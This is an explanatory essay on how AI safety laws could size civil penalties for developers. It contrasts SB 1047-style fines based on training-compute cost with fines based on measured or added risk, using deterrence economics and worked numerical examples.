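# Setting the size of civil penalties for AI developers: training cost or measured risk

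## What a civil penalty is for and what can set its size

A civil penalty is money that a person or company pays to the state for breaking a law, without a criminal conviction and separately from any compensation to victims. Legislatures attach civil penalties to laws on securities fraud, telephone privacy, pollution and, more recently, the development of advanced AI. An AI safety law typically requires developers to run safety tests, secure their models and report serious incidents. When a developer fails to do one of these things, a court or regulator must decide how much it owes, and the statute has to give them a quantity on which to base the amount.

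The penalty base is the quantity used to set the size of a fine. California's legislature chose the cost of the computing power used to train the model when it passed SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Other legislatures have used the developer's revenue or a fixed cap, which is a maximum dollar (or other currency) amount that applies equally to every developer under the law. The base could also be the risk that the violation created. A dangerous model can cost far less to train than a fairly harmless one, so the choice of base can change a fine by orders of magnitude.

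### Penalties and their neighbours

Damages go to victims, and a court sets them to match the victims' loss. A criminal fine, like a civil penalty, goes to the state, but it requires a conviction, which in the United States means proof beyond reasonable doubt. Economists and most regulators call both civil penalties and criminal fines "fines". An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something.

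Suppose a developer releases a model without a test that the law requires. An injunction could take the model off the market until it is tested, and damages would compensate people the model had hurt. The developer can owe a civil penalty even if the model has hurt nobody. AI safety laws rely on penalties mainly because the duties they impose are mostly precautions, and skipping a precaution usually leaves no victim to sue.

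In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy et al* (2024), the US Supreme Court distinguished civil penalties from compensation. The Commission had imposed a $300,000 penalty on an investment adviser and his firm through its in-house process. The Court treated the penalty as a punishment because the securities statutes tied its size to culpability, deterrence and the risk of repetition, and because the Commission had no duty to pass the money on to victims. The opinion, as quoted in the National Law Review, contrasts those considerations with "the size of the harm that must be remedied", meaning loss already suffered, which damages exist to repair. Harm can still affect the size of a penalty through deterrence, as the arithmetic below shows.

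In practice, penalties and compensation overlap somewhat. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) puts the penalties it collects into a fund. According to the CFPB's *What's the Civil Penalty Fund?*, it uses this money to pay people who were harmed by the violations and cannot expect full compensation elsewhere.

*Jarkesy* also gave defendants facing such penalties for securities fraud a right to a jury. In June 2026 the Court decided 8–1 that the Federal Communications Commission may keep assessing penalties on its own. TV Technology's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Levy Fines* puts the penalties at stake at $57 million for AT&T and $47 million for Verizon, over customers' location data. The agency won because its orders do not bind anyone to pay. A&O Shearman's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Power To Fine Regulated Parties Without Jury Trial* (2026) explains that if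 a carrier ignores the order, the government has to bring a civil suit and try the case afresh. So a federal agency that fined an AI developer might have to prove to a jury whatever facts the penalty base depends on. This right comes from the Seventh Amendment, which does not bind state courts; they follow their own constitutions.

### Maximum or formula

A statute can set a maximum and leave the court to choose a sum below it, usually with a list of factors to consider. Or it can give a formula for the amount, such as a fixed sum for each day of violation. A percentage of a base such as revenue can be either a maximum ("up to 5 per cent of revenue") or a formula ("5 per cent of revenue").

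If the law sets the maximum penalty too low, judges cannot impose an adequate fine, however bad the conduct. A high maximum may still deter nobody, because companies plan around the fine they expect to pay, and courts seldom impose the maximum for a first offence. Setting the fine by formula makes it easier to predict, but any flaw in the measure the formula uses will distort the fine.

### Coverage threshold and penalty base

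Most writing on computing power in AI law is about the coverage threshold (the test that decides which developers or models a law applies to), not fines.

The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100 processor running for a week at its rated 312 trillion operations a second performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 of these processors running at that ideal speed. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires its provider to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump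 has since revoked, set a reporting threshold ten times higher.

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds on practical grounds. Compute correlates with what models can do, it is easy to calculate, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it. But they would use it only as a first filter, because they consider it a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and a cruder one for large-scale harm. They therefore think it should not determine by itself which safeguards a developer must adopt. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the *George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, also treats the threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny.

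None of this settles whether compute should be a penalty base. A filter only has to be roughly right. If it catches a harmless model, the developer pays for some evaluations, and Heim and Koessler would let regulators lift precautionary measures that turn out to be unnecessary. A penalty base is used to calculate the fine or its ceiling, so any error in the base changes that amount. It is therefore consistent to support using compute to determine which developers a law covers and something else to set their fines.

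Using compute as the base for a penalty requires putting a price on it. Training cost is the price of the training compute, which SB 1047 would have calculated from average market prices for cloud computing, regardless of what the developer actually paid. It excludes salaries and data purchases. What else it excludes depends on how the compute is counted, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that there is no agreed standard. Estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data, and leave out earlier trial runs and later refinement. The EU's count also includes fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and the generation of synthetic data.

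Heim and Koessler think the exact method of counting compute hardly matters, since the compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a threshold but less so for a penalty base, because a count that is 30 per cent too high makes the fine, or its ceiling, 30 per cent too high.

The refinement stage also weakens the link between cost and ability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute, while fine-tuning, in the models they knew of in 2024, usually took around 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training. Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, can weaken the link further because the smaller model gains similar abilities at a lower cost.

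### Risk of a system, risk from a violation

Two quantities are easy to confuse when basing a penalty on risk. The first, system risk, is the probability and severity of the harm that a model could cause or enable, given how it is deployed and safeguarded. Heim and Koessler use "model" for the weights (the numbers that training produces) and the source code, and "system" for everything around them, such as the interface through which users reach the model. The same weights therefore carry a different level of system risk behind a monitored service than as a free download.

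Added risk is the increase in expected harm that one violation causes. If skipping a test raises the chance of a $10 billion accident from one in a thousand to three in a thousand, the added risk is $20 million. Filing a report a day late can add almost no risk even when the system is very dangerous, while a violation that removes a modest system's only effective safeguard can add a lot.

Regulators and developers can't observe either quantity directly, so they work with measured risk, a fallible estimate based on tests, expert judgement or incident records. Many of the tests are evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Heim and Koessler consider risk estimates and capability evaluations better guides to risk than compute, but much harder to measure.

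### The deterrence rule

How large does a fine have to be? The standard answer comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, the reprint of an essay from 1968, assumed that people break a law when the expected benefit to them exceeds what they could get by other means. He wrote the expected utility of an offence as

p · U(Y − F) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

where Y is the gain from the offence, F the fine, U the value the offender puts on money, and p the detection probability, meaning the chance that the authorities find the violation and penalise it.

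For a company that cares only about its average result in money (a "risk-neutral" one), the expression shrinks to Y − pF. When the violation is a skipped precaution, the gain is the saving, s. Violating is then worth s − pF and complying is worth nothing extra, so the fine deters when

pF > s, or equivalently F > s/p.

If a developer saves $1 million by skipping a check and has a one in ten chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $10 million for the violation to lose money on average.

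This rule leaves out harm. To include it, let h be the expected harm from the violation, or its added risk, and set the fine at h/p. The violator pays the fine with probability p, so the average payment is p × h/p = h, the whole expected harm to others. If the $1 million check prevents $3 million of expected harm, the fine is $30 million and the company runs the check. If the check prevents only $200,000, the fine is $2 million and the company skips it. Economists accept the second result because it spares society a $1 million precaution against a $200,000 harm. Becker's own formula sets the fine equal to the marginal harm if catching offenders costs nothing, and otherwise adds the cost of catching them.

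Legislators may well not accept it. To the complaint that fines let people buy an offence, Becker replied that a prison term is also a price, in months. But a legislature that has made a test compulsory presumably wants it done, and then Jeremy Bentham's older rule, which Becker quotes, fits better. Under that rule, the evil of the punishment must exceed the advantage of the offence, so the fine must be above s/p.

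Where harm exceeds the saving, the two rules lead to the same conduct, because h/p is then larger than s/p. Under both rules the regulator has to know p, but the first also requires an estimate of what the company saved, and the second an estimate of the harm. The harm estimate does not have to be very accurate. In the example with $3 million of harm, the regulator could underestimate h by almost two-thirds and the company would still run the check.

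The developer's size appears in neither formula. Becker explicitly said that fines should depend on the harm, not on the offender's income. Bentham had argued that fines should vary with the offender's fortune, because a fixed sum burdens the poor more than the rich. The debate over penalty bases for AI partly repeats this disagreement, with revenue and training cost used as measures of fortune. For a risk-neutral company, Becker is right on the arithmetic. Size matters only indirectly, for instance if larger developers save more by skipping precautions.

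This calculation rests on assumptions that don't always hold in real cases. It assumes the company can pay the full fine, but an insolvent company pays only what it has. If victims can also win damages, those damages already charge the company for part of h, and adding a fine of the full h/p would charge it for that part twice. And if only the product pF mattered, a state trying to save money would catch very few offenders and impose enormous fines on them. Becker recognized that this follows from his model, but noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is so severe. He also cited studies of seven felonies in which the chance of conviction usually affected crime more than the severity of punishment did, which suggests that a bigger fine may not fully make up for weak detection. Those studies concerned crimes such as burglary and car theft, though, and a company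 with a legal department may respond differently.

### Two developers

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, are covered by the same AI safety law. Each skips the same required safety test and has a 25 per cent chance of being caught. Developer A trained a large model from scratch. Developer B, a company worth $50 million, made its model by distillation.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
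| Training cost of the model | $500 million | $8 million |
| Saving from skipping the test (s) | $10 million | $2 million |
| Expected harm added by skipping it (h) | $20 million | $200 million |
| Detection probability (p) | 25% | 25% |

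## The case for tying penalties to training cost

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have covered developers that spent over $100 million training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and developers that spent over $10 million fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. They would have had to write a safety protocol before training, be able to shut the model down, assess it before release, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The governor vetoed the bill, so no court ever applied its penalty clause, but legislators in Massachusetts and New York took up the formula in early 2025.

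### The penalty clause in SB 1047

The bill would have let California's Attorney General seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train a model for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for any later one. That cost was to be calculated at average market prices for cloud computing. A developer whose model cost $100 million, the minimum under the main coverage test, would have faced at most $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. For a $1 billion model, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million. The bill listed considerations for courts deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, but none for choosing a penalty below the maximum.

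The Attorney General could have sought this penalty only for a violation that caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or that constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". That restriction is odd in a law made up mostly of precautions. If a developer skipped a required assessment and the model turned out to be harmless, the state could still have asked for an injunction, but probably not for a fine.

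The clause also did not specify how to count violations. Suppose an investigation after an accident finds that a developer had no working shutdown procedure, skipped its assessment and failed to report an earlier incident. A court could treat these failures together as a first violation, with a maximum penalty of 10 per cent of training cost. Or it could treat the second and third failures as later violations and allow up to 70 per cent (10 + 30 + 30). The bill limited the total for related violations to $10 million for auditors and operators of computing clusters, but set no such limit for developers.

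*SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June hearing, describes a penalty of the same 10 and 30 per cent, but of "the cost, excluding labor, to develop the covered model". By the end of August legislators had replaced development cost with the cost of compute at market prices.

The new wording made the base smaller and easier to establish. Development cost without labour would presumably include data licences, and perhaps failed experiments and a share of the company's buildings and equipment. Working it out would mean going through the developer's accounts and deciding, for example, how fast its processors lose value. The final version needs only a quantity of compute and a price. It also treats companies that own their data centres the same as companies that rent them.

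The trigger for penalties changed over the same summer. In the June analysis, injunctions, damages and shutdown orders were available only after harm or an imminent threat, while the penalty was listed separately, without that condition. The final bill applied that condition to the penalty and let the Attorney General seek an injunction or damages for any violation.

### Massachusetts and New York

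The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), a bill usually called S.37, copied the California clause at half the rates. Senator Barry Finegold filed it in January 2025. The maximum penalty is 5 per cent of the cost of training compute for a first violation and 15 per cent for later ones, again at average cloud prices at the time of training. The trigger has the same wording, including the start date of 1 January 2026. Finegold also halved the sums for auditors and cluster operators, so he seems to have accepted California's structure but considered its penalties twice as harsh as necessary.

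New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) followed in March 2025. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025), written by a firm that tracks state bills, reports penalties of up to 5 per cent of "total compute costs" for a first violation and 15 per cent after that, the same rates as in Massachusetts. But it describes the penalties as applying to violations of the bill's transparency requirements and mentions no need for harm or imminent danger, so Assemblymember Alex Bores, who introduced the bill, appears to have borrowed the Massachusetts formula without that condition.

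New York's bill is less clear about which compute costs count. MeriTalk's *New York's AI Legislation Sparks Industry Backlash* describes the base as the training cost of the violator's model, but "total compute costs" could mean everything a company has spent on training. The two readings could give very different amounts. The New York State Senate's original print defined a "large developer" as one that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models (the most advanced ones, as the bill defined them), including at least one that cost more than $5 million. If such a company broke the law with a $6 million model, 5 per cent of that model's cost would be $300,000, while 5 per cent of the company's total would be more than $5 million.

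According to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), the version that New York's legislature passed set fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million instead of using the formula. SB 1047's percentages give the same sums for a model that cost $100 million to train.

### Reasons for using the cost of compute

The California legislators gave no reason for basing penalties on training cost in the findings that open SB 1047, and the committee's summary of the bill gives none either. The findings do commit the state to keeping AI innovation open to academic researchers and startups, and the committee defended the $100 million coverage threshold by saying that it spared startups. Capping fines at a percentage of training cost fits that aim, because a cheaper model brings a smaller maximum fine, but neither document makes that connection. The case that follows is therefore a reconstruction,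 and some of it comes from Heim and Koessler, who argued for compute as a coverage threshold, not as a way to set fines.

One advantage of tying penalties to training cost is that a penalty can be calculated even if the model has earned no revenue and done no harm. A developer can break a safety law long before it sells a model, and it may never sell the model if it gives the weights away or uses it only inside the company. Training cost works less well as a basis for penalties when the violation occurs at the start of training. SB 1047 required a safety protocol and a shutdown capability before training began, but a developer caught without them in the second week would have used only a small part of the compute that the penalty was based on. A statute could instead base the penalty on planned compute, which developers have to estimate anyway to book or build enough processors.

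People outside the company can also check its training cost. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer that bought enough compute to train a covered model, and to record how the customer paid and when it used the cluster. Operators would have had to keep these records for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request. The Attorney General could then have compared them with the developer's own account. But a developer that trains in its own data centre has no separate operator, so the state would have had to rely on auditors and the developer's logs. MultiState reports that the first version of the RAISE Act also required the annual audit to include an updated total of compute costs, so the state would have known the base for a penalty before any violation came to light.

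The fine would also grow with what the developer has at stake. The deterrence rule from the previous section shows what this can achieve. Let C be the training cost, s the saving from the violation and p the detection probability. If courts impose the maximum of 10 per cent, a first violation loses money on average when

0.10 × C × p > s, or equivalently s/C < 0.10 × p.

If a violation has a 25 per cent chance of being detected, the fine deters any violation that saves less than 2.5 per cent of training cost. So if safety precautions cost about the same share of training cost at every company, a single rate deters large and small developers equally well, and the legislature does not have to raise it as models become more expensive.

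That assumption is plausible for some precautions, such as a long series of tests, which takes more compute on a bigger model. But the cost of an audit or a written protocol hardly depends on the model's size. Suppose an audit costs $3 million. A developer with a $100 million model would face a maximum fine of $10 million for skipping it, but an expected fine of only $2.5 million, so it would save money by skipping. A developer with a $500 million model would expect to pay $12.5 million and would hire the auditor. The formula is lenient towards smaller developers, which may be good for competition but is a weakness if their models are dangerous.

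Training cost is also an imperfect guide to a company's means. It shows how much a company could spend at one time. A startup that spent most of its investors' money on one training run may have little left to pay a fine, while a company with huge advertising profits may have trained a cheap model.

Prosecutors would probably most value not having to put a number on risk. Under SB 1047, they would have had to show that the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat, which could be hard. The maximum penalty would then have depended on how many processors were used in training, for how many hours, and at what price. Prosecutors would not have had to persuade a court that the chance of a catastrophe had risen by one in a thousand rather than one in ten thousand.

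R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, which opposes the New York bill, argues that linking fines to compute spending penalises the resources behind AI research. This is partly right, but the effect on a developer that intends to obey the law is small. Suppose the developer sees a 2 per cent chance of having to pay the maximum fine for an accidental violation. At New York's rate of 5 per cent, another $100 million of compute raises the maximum fine by $5 million and the expected fine by $100,000, or 0.1 per cent of the extra spending. That seems too little to make anyone cancel a training run.

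The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, made nearly the opposite complaint. MeriTalk quotes its director of government relations as saying that the bill would favour the tech giants and tie up small developers in red tape. That may be true of the paperwork, but the penalty was one of the few parts of the bill that favoured small developers, because it was lower for models that cost less.

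### Working out the fine

Converting a quantity of compute into a fine takes a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose a model has just reached SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In round figures, the developer used processors rated at 1,000 trillion operations a second, which ran at 40 per cent of that speed in practice, and cloud companies charged an average of $2 per processor-hour.

1. Each processor performs 400 trillion operations a second, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour.
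2. The training run takes 10²⁶ ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸), or about 69 million processor-hours.
3. At $2 an hour, the training cost is about $139 million.
4. The maximum penalty is about $13.9 million for a first violation and $41.7 million for a later one.

The maximum penalty depends heavily on the price of computing time. At $3 an hour, the maximum for a first violation would be about $21 million. At $1.40 an hour, the training run would cost $97 million, which is below the $100 million floor, so the law would not apply to the model.

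SB 1047 did not specify which processor's price to use. The slower Nvidia A100, at 40 per cent of its rated speed, would need about 223 million hours for the same run. If a court multiplied those hours by $2 an hour, the average price across all types of processor, the cost would be $445 million and the maximum fine $44.5 million, more than three times as much for the same number of operations. To avoid this, a regulator would have to publish a price for each type of processor, or one price per operation.

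The two parts of the bill also used slightly different dates. The coverage test used prices "at the start of training" and accepted the developer's reasonable assessment. The penalty clause used prices "at the time of training" and did not mention the developer's assessment. If prices fell during a run of several months, the penalty could be based on a lower figure than the one that brought the model under the law. Better drafting could fix this small problem.

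The 10 per cent rule gives opposite results when applied to the two developers in the previous section's example. The table assumes that the court always imposes the maximum.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost | $500 million | $8 million |
| Fine for a first violation (10%) | $50 million | $0.8 million |
| Expected fine at 25% detection | $12.5 million | $0.2 million |
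| Saving from skipping the test | $10 million | $2 million |
| Does the fine deter? | Yes | No |

Developer A loses $2.5 million on average by skipping the test, so it runs the test. Developer B gains $1.8 million on average by skipping it. Even at the 30 per cent rate for later violations, B's fine would be $2.4 million and its expected fine $0.6 million, well under what it saves. To deter B's first violation, the maximum fine would have to be above 100 per cent of its training cost. B's violation is also the more harmful one, adding $200 million of expected harm compared with $20 million for A's.

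SB 1047 would not have covered Developer B, because an $8 million model falls below both of the bill's cost thresholds. The example shows what would happen if a legislature lowered those thresholds to cover cheap but capable models and kept the same penalty formula.

California's trigger would have weakened the deterrent for Developer A too. Suppose the state finds 25 per cent of skipped tests, but only one in five of those has caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The chance of a fine is then 5 per cent, the expected fine is $2.5 million, and A saves money by skipping the test. To restore the deterrent, the state would have to raise the maximum fine above 40 per cent of training cost or remove the trigger.

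### What counts as training

The example has so far treated Developer A's $500 million as known, though there is no agreed way to count training compute. Suppose A spent $350 million on pre-training, $90 million on reinforcement learning (training in which the model tries answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones) and $60 million on generating synthetic data. It also spent $120 million, not included in the $500 million, on runs it later abandoned. The fine depends on which of these costs the law counts.

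| What the law counts | Training cost | Fine (10%) | Expected fine | Does it deter A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | $350 million | $35 million | $8.75 million | No |
| Plus reinforcement learning | $440 million | $44 million | $11 million | Yes |
| Plus synthetic data | $500 million | $50 million | $12.5 million | Yes |
| Plus abandoned runs | $620 million | $62 million | $15.5 million | Yes |

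A few years ago, it hardly mattered whether a fine was based on pre-training compute alone or on all training compute. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, puts pre-training at 90 to 99 per cent of total training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Leaving out the rest would have lowered a fine by a tenth at most. Since then, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation, and Epoch AI notes that regulators' counts often omit the compute these use.

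New York's lawmakers soon changed their definition. The RAISE Act they passed in 2025 counted only the cost of the "final training run". The amended text from the New York State Senate includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Both definitions apply to the coverage threshold, since New York had dropped the percentage fines by then. Still, they show that a legislature can define which training counts in a sentence or two, and that it may need to revise the definition when training methods change.

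The most detailed industry rules for measuring training compute come from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. Its *Issue Brief* gives seven principles, which mostly lead to a narrow count. They exclude discarded versions of a model and calculations that a developer repeats only to save memory. They treat separately trained systems as separate models, even if the developer sells them as one product. They allow approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent.

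The Forum's principles are sensible for coverage thresholds, their intended use, where compute stands in for what a model can do. An abandoned run does not make the final model more capable, at least not directly, so counting it would make the estimate worse. But if a fine is supposed to reflect the size of the developer's investment, its base should include abandoned runs, because the company paid for them and learned from them. Repeated calculations also cost money. Repeating the whole forward pass (the step in which the model produces its outputs during training) adds roughly a third to the arithmetic, since the rest of each training step takes about twice as much as the forward pass. Even the 5 per cent tolerance could move Developer A's maximum fine by $2.5 million.

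The Forum also recommends counting every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. But processors can usually do low-precision arithmetic faster, so a million low-precision operations take less processor time and cost less than a million high-precision ones. This is another reason to base a fine on processor-hours rather than operations. Processor-hours are also easier to check against a cloud bill, and they automatically include the repeated calculations.

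A larger difficulty is that developers often build several products on one base model. Suppose a company spends $400 million on the base and $50 million on fine-tuning one product, and then breaks the law with that product. If the maximum fine is 10% of training cost, it could be $5 million if the law counts only the fine-tuning, or $45 million if it counts the base as well. If four products share the base and the law assigns each a quarter of its cost, the maximum is $15 million.

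SB 1047 addressed some of these cases. It treated a copy fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, as a "derivative" of the original, and the penalty clause referred to the cost of the original covered model. Above that number of operations, the fine-tuned version became a covered model itself, and the clause did not specify whether its training included the work on the base model. At the prices in the worked example, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost about $42 million. A company that spent $20 million on fine-tuning would have faced a maximum penalty of $40 million, based on the cost of the base model. One that spent $50 million could have argued that its maximum was only $5 million, a result the bill's drafters are very unlikely to have intended.

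Distillation makes it harder to decide which costs belong to a model. Say a company trains a $400 million teacher model, never releases it, and uses its outputs to train a $20 million model for sale. If fines are capped at 10 percent of training cost, the maximum is $2 million when the law counts only the released model and $42 million when it also counts the teacher. Counting the teacher seems right, because the same company paid for both models and the smaller one got its abilities from the larger one.

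Counting the teacher model's cost is less obviously right for Developer B, which may have used another company's model as its teacher. If that model cost $500 million, adding it to B's $8 million gives a maximum fine of $50.8 million and an expected fine of $12.7 million. B would be deterred, but the maximum fine would be more than the company is worth, and B would owe it because of money that somebody else spent. B may not know what the teacher cost. If ten companies distilled the same model, the law would count the same $500 million ten times. A compromise would be to count the teacher's full training cost only when the developer, or a company it controls, trained the teacher, and otherwise to count only the cost of the compute used to produce the outputs that the developer's model learned from. B's maximum fine would then go back to a little over $0.8 million.

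New York's legislature chose a similar compromise for coverage. The version of the bill in AGORA included a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. Developer B's model would have met that test, but B itself would have been covered only if it had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

A wide count can also raise the maximum fine for developers who make their models safer. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests takes compute, and so does retraining it after testers find a problem. If a company spends $20 million on this, a 10 per cent rule raises its maximum fine by $2 million. This discourages safety work only weakly, because the $20 million matters far more to the company than a possible addition to a fine it may never pay. Still, a safety law should not discourage safety work at all, and a legislature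 could exempt such work from the count.

The exemption would lead to disputes over what counts as safety work. A single reinforcement learning run often makes a model both more useful and less likely to help with a crime, and the developer would have an incentive to call the whole run safety work. An exemption only for separate systems, such as a filter that checks a model's answers, would be easier to apply. Under the Forum's principles such a filter already counts as a separate model. But this rule would favour filters over safety training inside the model, even where the training works better. A legislature could instead exempt no safety work and accept a slightly higher maximum penalty. Or it could exempt only compute that an auditor has agreed was for safety, though the auditor would then have to judge the purpose of each training run.

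## The case for tying penalties to measured risk

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, largely because it selected models by their cost and computing power. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) argued that small, specialised models may prove as dangerous as large ones, so a law that covers only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a system. It would have held large models to strict standards even for trivial tasks.

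These are objections to the coverage threshold. Newsom wanted severe and enforceable consequences for bad actors, but he did not mention the bill's penalties of 10 and 30 per cent or suggest another way to set them. His reasoning also applies to fines, however, because the developer of a cheap but dangerous model, like Developer B, would face only a small fine.

Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, think AI rules should depend mainly on what people use a model for and whether its training data suit that use. They point out that an inexperienced teenager driving a small car at 90 miles an hour is more dangerous than a careful driver crawling through a city in a heavy pickup truck. They would keep compute as a trigger for closer scrutiny, and they do not discuss fines. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a post on the blog TheZvi, answers this kind of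 argument by saying that nobody can enforce limits on use once a developer has built a system unsafely. A fine based on use would have a similar problem, because it would depend partly on what the developer's customers chose to do.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, rank compute below capabilities and risk estimates, much as Heim and Koessler do, and conclude that compute should not be used directly in high-stakes decisions. But they are referring to decisions about whether to start a large training run or release a model, and they consider current risk estimates too unreliable to be the sole basis for even those decisions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) goes a little further, proposing limits on the expected harm from misuse such as cyberattacks and the development of biological weapons, and naming enforcement as an eventual use for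 those limits.

None of these works proposes a fine calculated from measured risk, and such a proposal is hard to find elsewhere. *AI Model Registries* (2024) recommends fining AI developers a percentage of their annual turnover. The closest proposal is a fee, described in Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), that developers above a compute threshold would pay the government for each training run. The fee would be based on experts' estimates of the chance of disaster, and in return the government would cover the disasters that private insurers cannot. Developers would owe it even if they obeyed every law, so it is closer to a tax than to a penalty.

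Trout also recommends basing the fee on "effective compute", the number of training operations adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Yet he criticises the fees that the US government charged nuclear operators for a similar scheme, because they were based on a plant's maximum power output and so gave operators no reason to run the plant more carefully. A fee based only on effective compute would have the same fault. The case for risk-based fines therefore has to be pieced together, mostly from the economics of deterrence and from work on liability and insurance.

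### Three kinds of risk-based fine

A legislature could base a fine on system risk, for example by charging 1 per cent of the harm the model is expected to cause in a year. It could instead base the fine on the risk added by the violation and set it at h/p, where h is the expected added harm and p is the probability of detection. Or it could wait until harm has occurred and base the fine on that.

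Suppose one developer runs a model with an expected harm of $2 billion a year and files a routine report a day late, which adds about $10,000 of expected harm. Another developer runs a customer-service model and illegally switches off the filter that stops it from helping with fraud. This raises the model's expected harm from $10 million to $60 million a year. The regulator finds a quarter of such violations, and neither of these two has hurt anyone yet.

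| Basis of the fine | Late report, dangerous model | Filter switched off, modest model |
|---|---|---|
| System risk (1%) | $20 million | $0.6 million |
| Added risk (h/p) | $40,000 | $200 million |
| Harm that has occurred | $0 | $0 |

The fine based on system risk is $20 million for the first developer, which reported late, and $0.6 million for the second, which was missing a filter. The first fine is more than 30 times higher, mostly because it penalizes the developer for running a dangerous model, which the law allows. If system risk set only the maximum fine, a court could reduce the $20 million, but it still could not fine the second developer more than $0.6 million.

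System risk is easier to estimate than added risk. A regulator may already have evaluations of the model as it is, whereas added risk also requires an estimate of what would have happened if the developer had obeyed the law. The added risk from a late report could be large. If a developer delays reporting that criminals have stolen its model, for example, the authorities lose time they could have used to warn people.

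Added risk also needs a baseline. Koessler and colleagues discuss a related quantity, "marginal risk", the increase in risk that an AI system causes. They would state it in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. But they are unsure whether the baseline should include competitors' systems. If it did, the developer that removed its filter could argue that its violation added no risk because criminals would otherwise have used a rival's unfiltered model, and the rival could argue the same. A statute could prevent this by requiring courts to assume that every other developer obeys the law.

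A fine based on actual harm avoids these questions, although someone still has to show that the violation caused the harm. But it also depends on luck. Two developers could skip the same test, and one might owe nothing while the other owed billions. This would matter little for deterrence if both could pay any fine, because each would consider the average over all outcomes. It matters a great deal for a company with limited assets, as the case of Developer B shows below.

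### Matching the fine to the harm

The main argument for using added risk is that it gives companies the strongest incentive where most is at stake. Under the h/p rule, a company that can pay will spend up to h on the precaution. The two developers in the running example would face these fines:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm added by skipping the test (h) | $20 million | $200 million |
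| Fine (h/p, with 25% detection) | $80 million | $800 million |
| Expected fine, if the developer can pay | $20 million | $200 million |
| Saving from skipping the test | $10 million | $2 million |

If both developers could pay these fines, both would run the test, whereas only A would under SB 1047's 10 per cent rule. Because the risk-based fine does not depend on how B trained its model, nobody has to decide whether the cost of another company's teacher model counts towards B's training cost, and the legislature does not have to rewrite the penalty clause whenever training methods change.

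The same argument applies to choices within one company. Koessler and colleagues point out that risk estimates can put very different dangers in the same units, such as deaths or dollars, which helps a company divide its safety budget consistently. Suppose a developer has time for only one of two required tests before a release. The cybersecurity test would prevent $5 million of expected harm, and the biological weapons test $50 million. If the fine for skipping either is the same, the developer will probably run the cheaper test. If fines are based on added risk, and both violations are equally likely to be detected, the expected fine for skipping the biological weapons test is ten times as large.

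All of this assumes that someone can estimate h reasonably well, which is the main practical doubt about the whole approach.

### A reason to avoid the worse violation

A company that has already broken the law may still be deciding whether to do something worse. For this reason, Stigler (1974) argued in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, that penalties must rise with the seriousness of the offence. If the state cuts off a thief's hand for stealing $5, he may as well steal $5,000. Economists use the term "marginal deterrence" for the extra discouragement that comes from penalising a worse offence more heavily.

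Suppose a law sets every fine at $40 million and a developer has already skipped a test. It could save another $5 million by switching off the monitoring that catches users who build malware, which would add $60 million of expected harm. If investigators would find both violations or neither, and a court would impose a single fine, the second violation would add nothing to the developer's expected fine. If fines were instead set by dividing the added expected harm by a 25 per cent chance of detection, switching off the monitoring would add $240 million to the fine and $60 million to the expected fine. The developer would leave the monitoring on because the added expected fine would exceed the $5 million saving.

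A uniform fine can still provide some marginal deterrence if, as Stigler expects, the state pursues serious offenders more tenaciously. If switching off the monitoring raised the chance of detection from 25 to 40 per cent, the expected fine would rise from $10 million to $16 million. The extra $6 million would just outweigh the saving.

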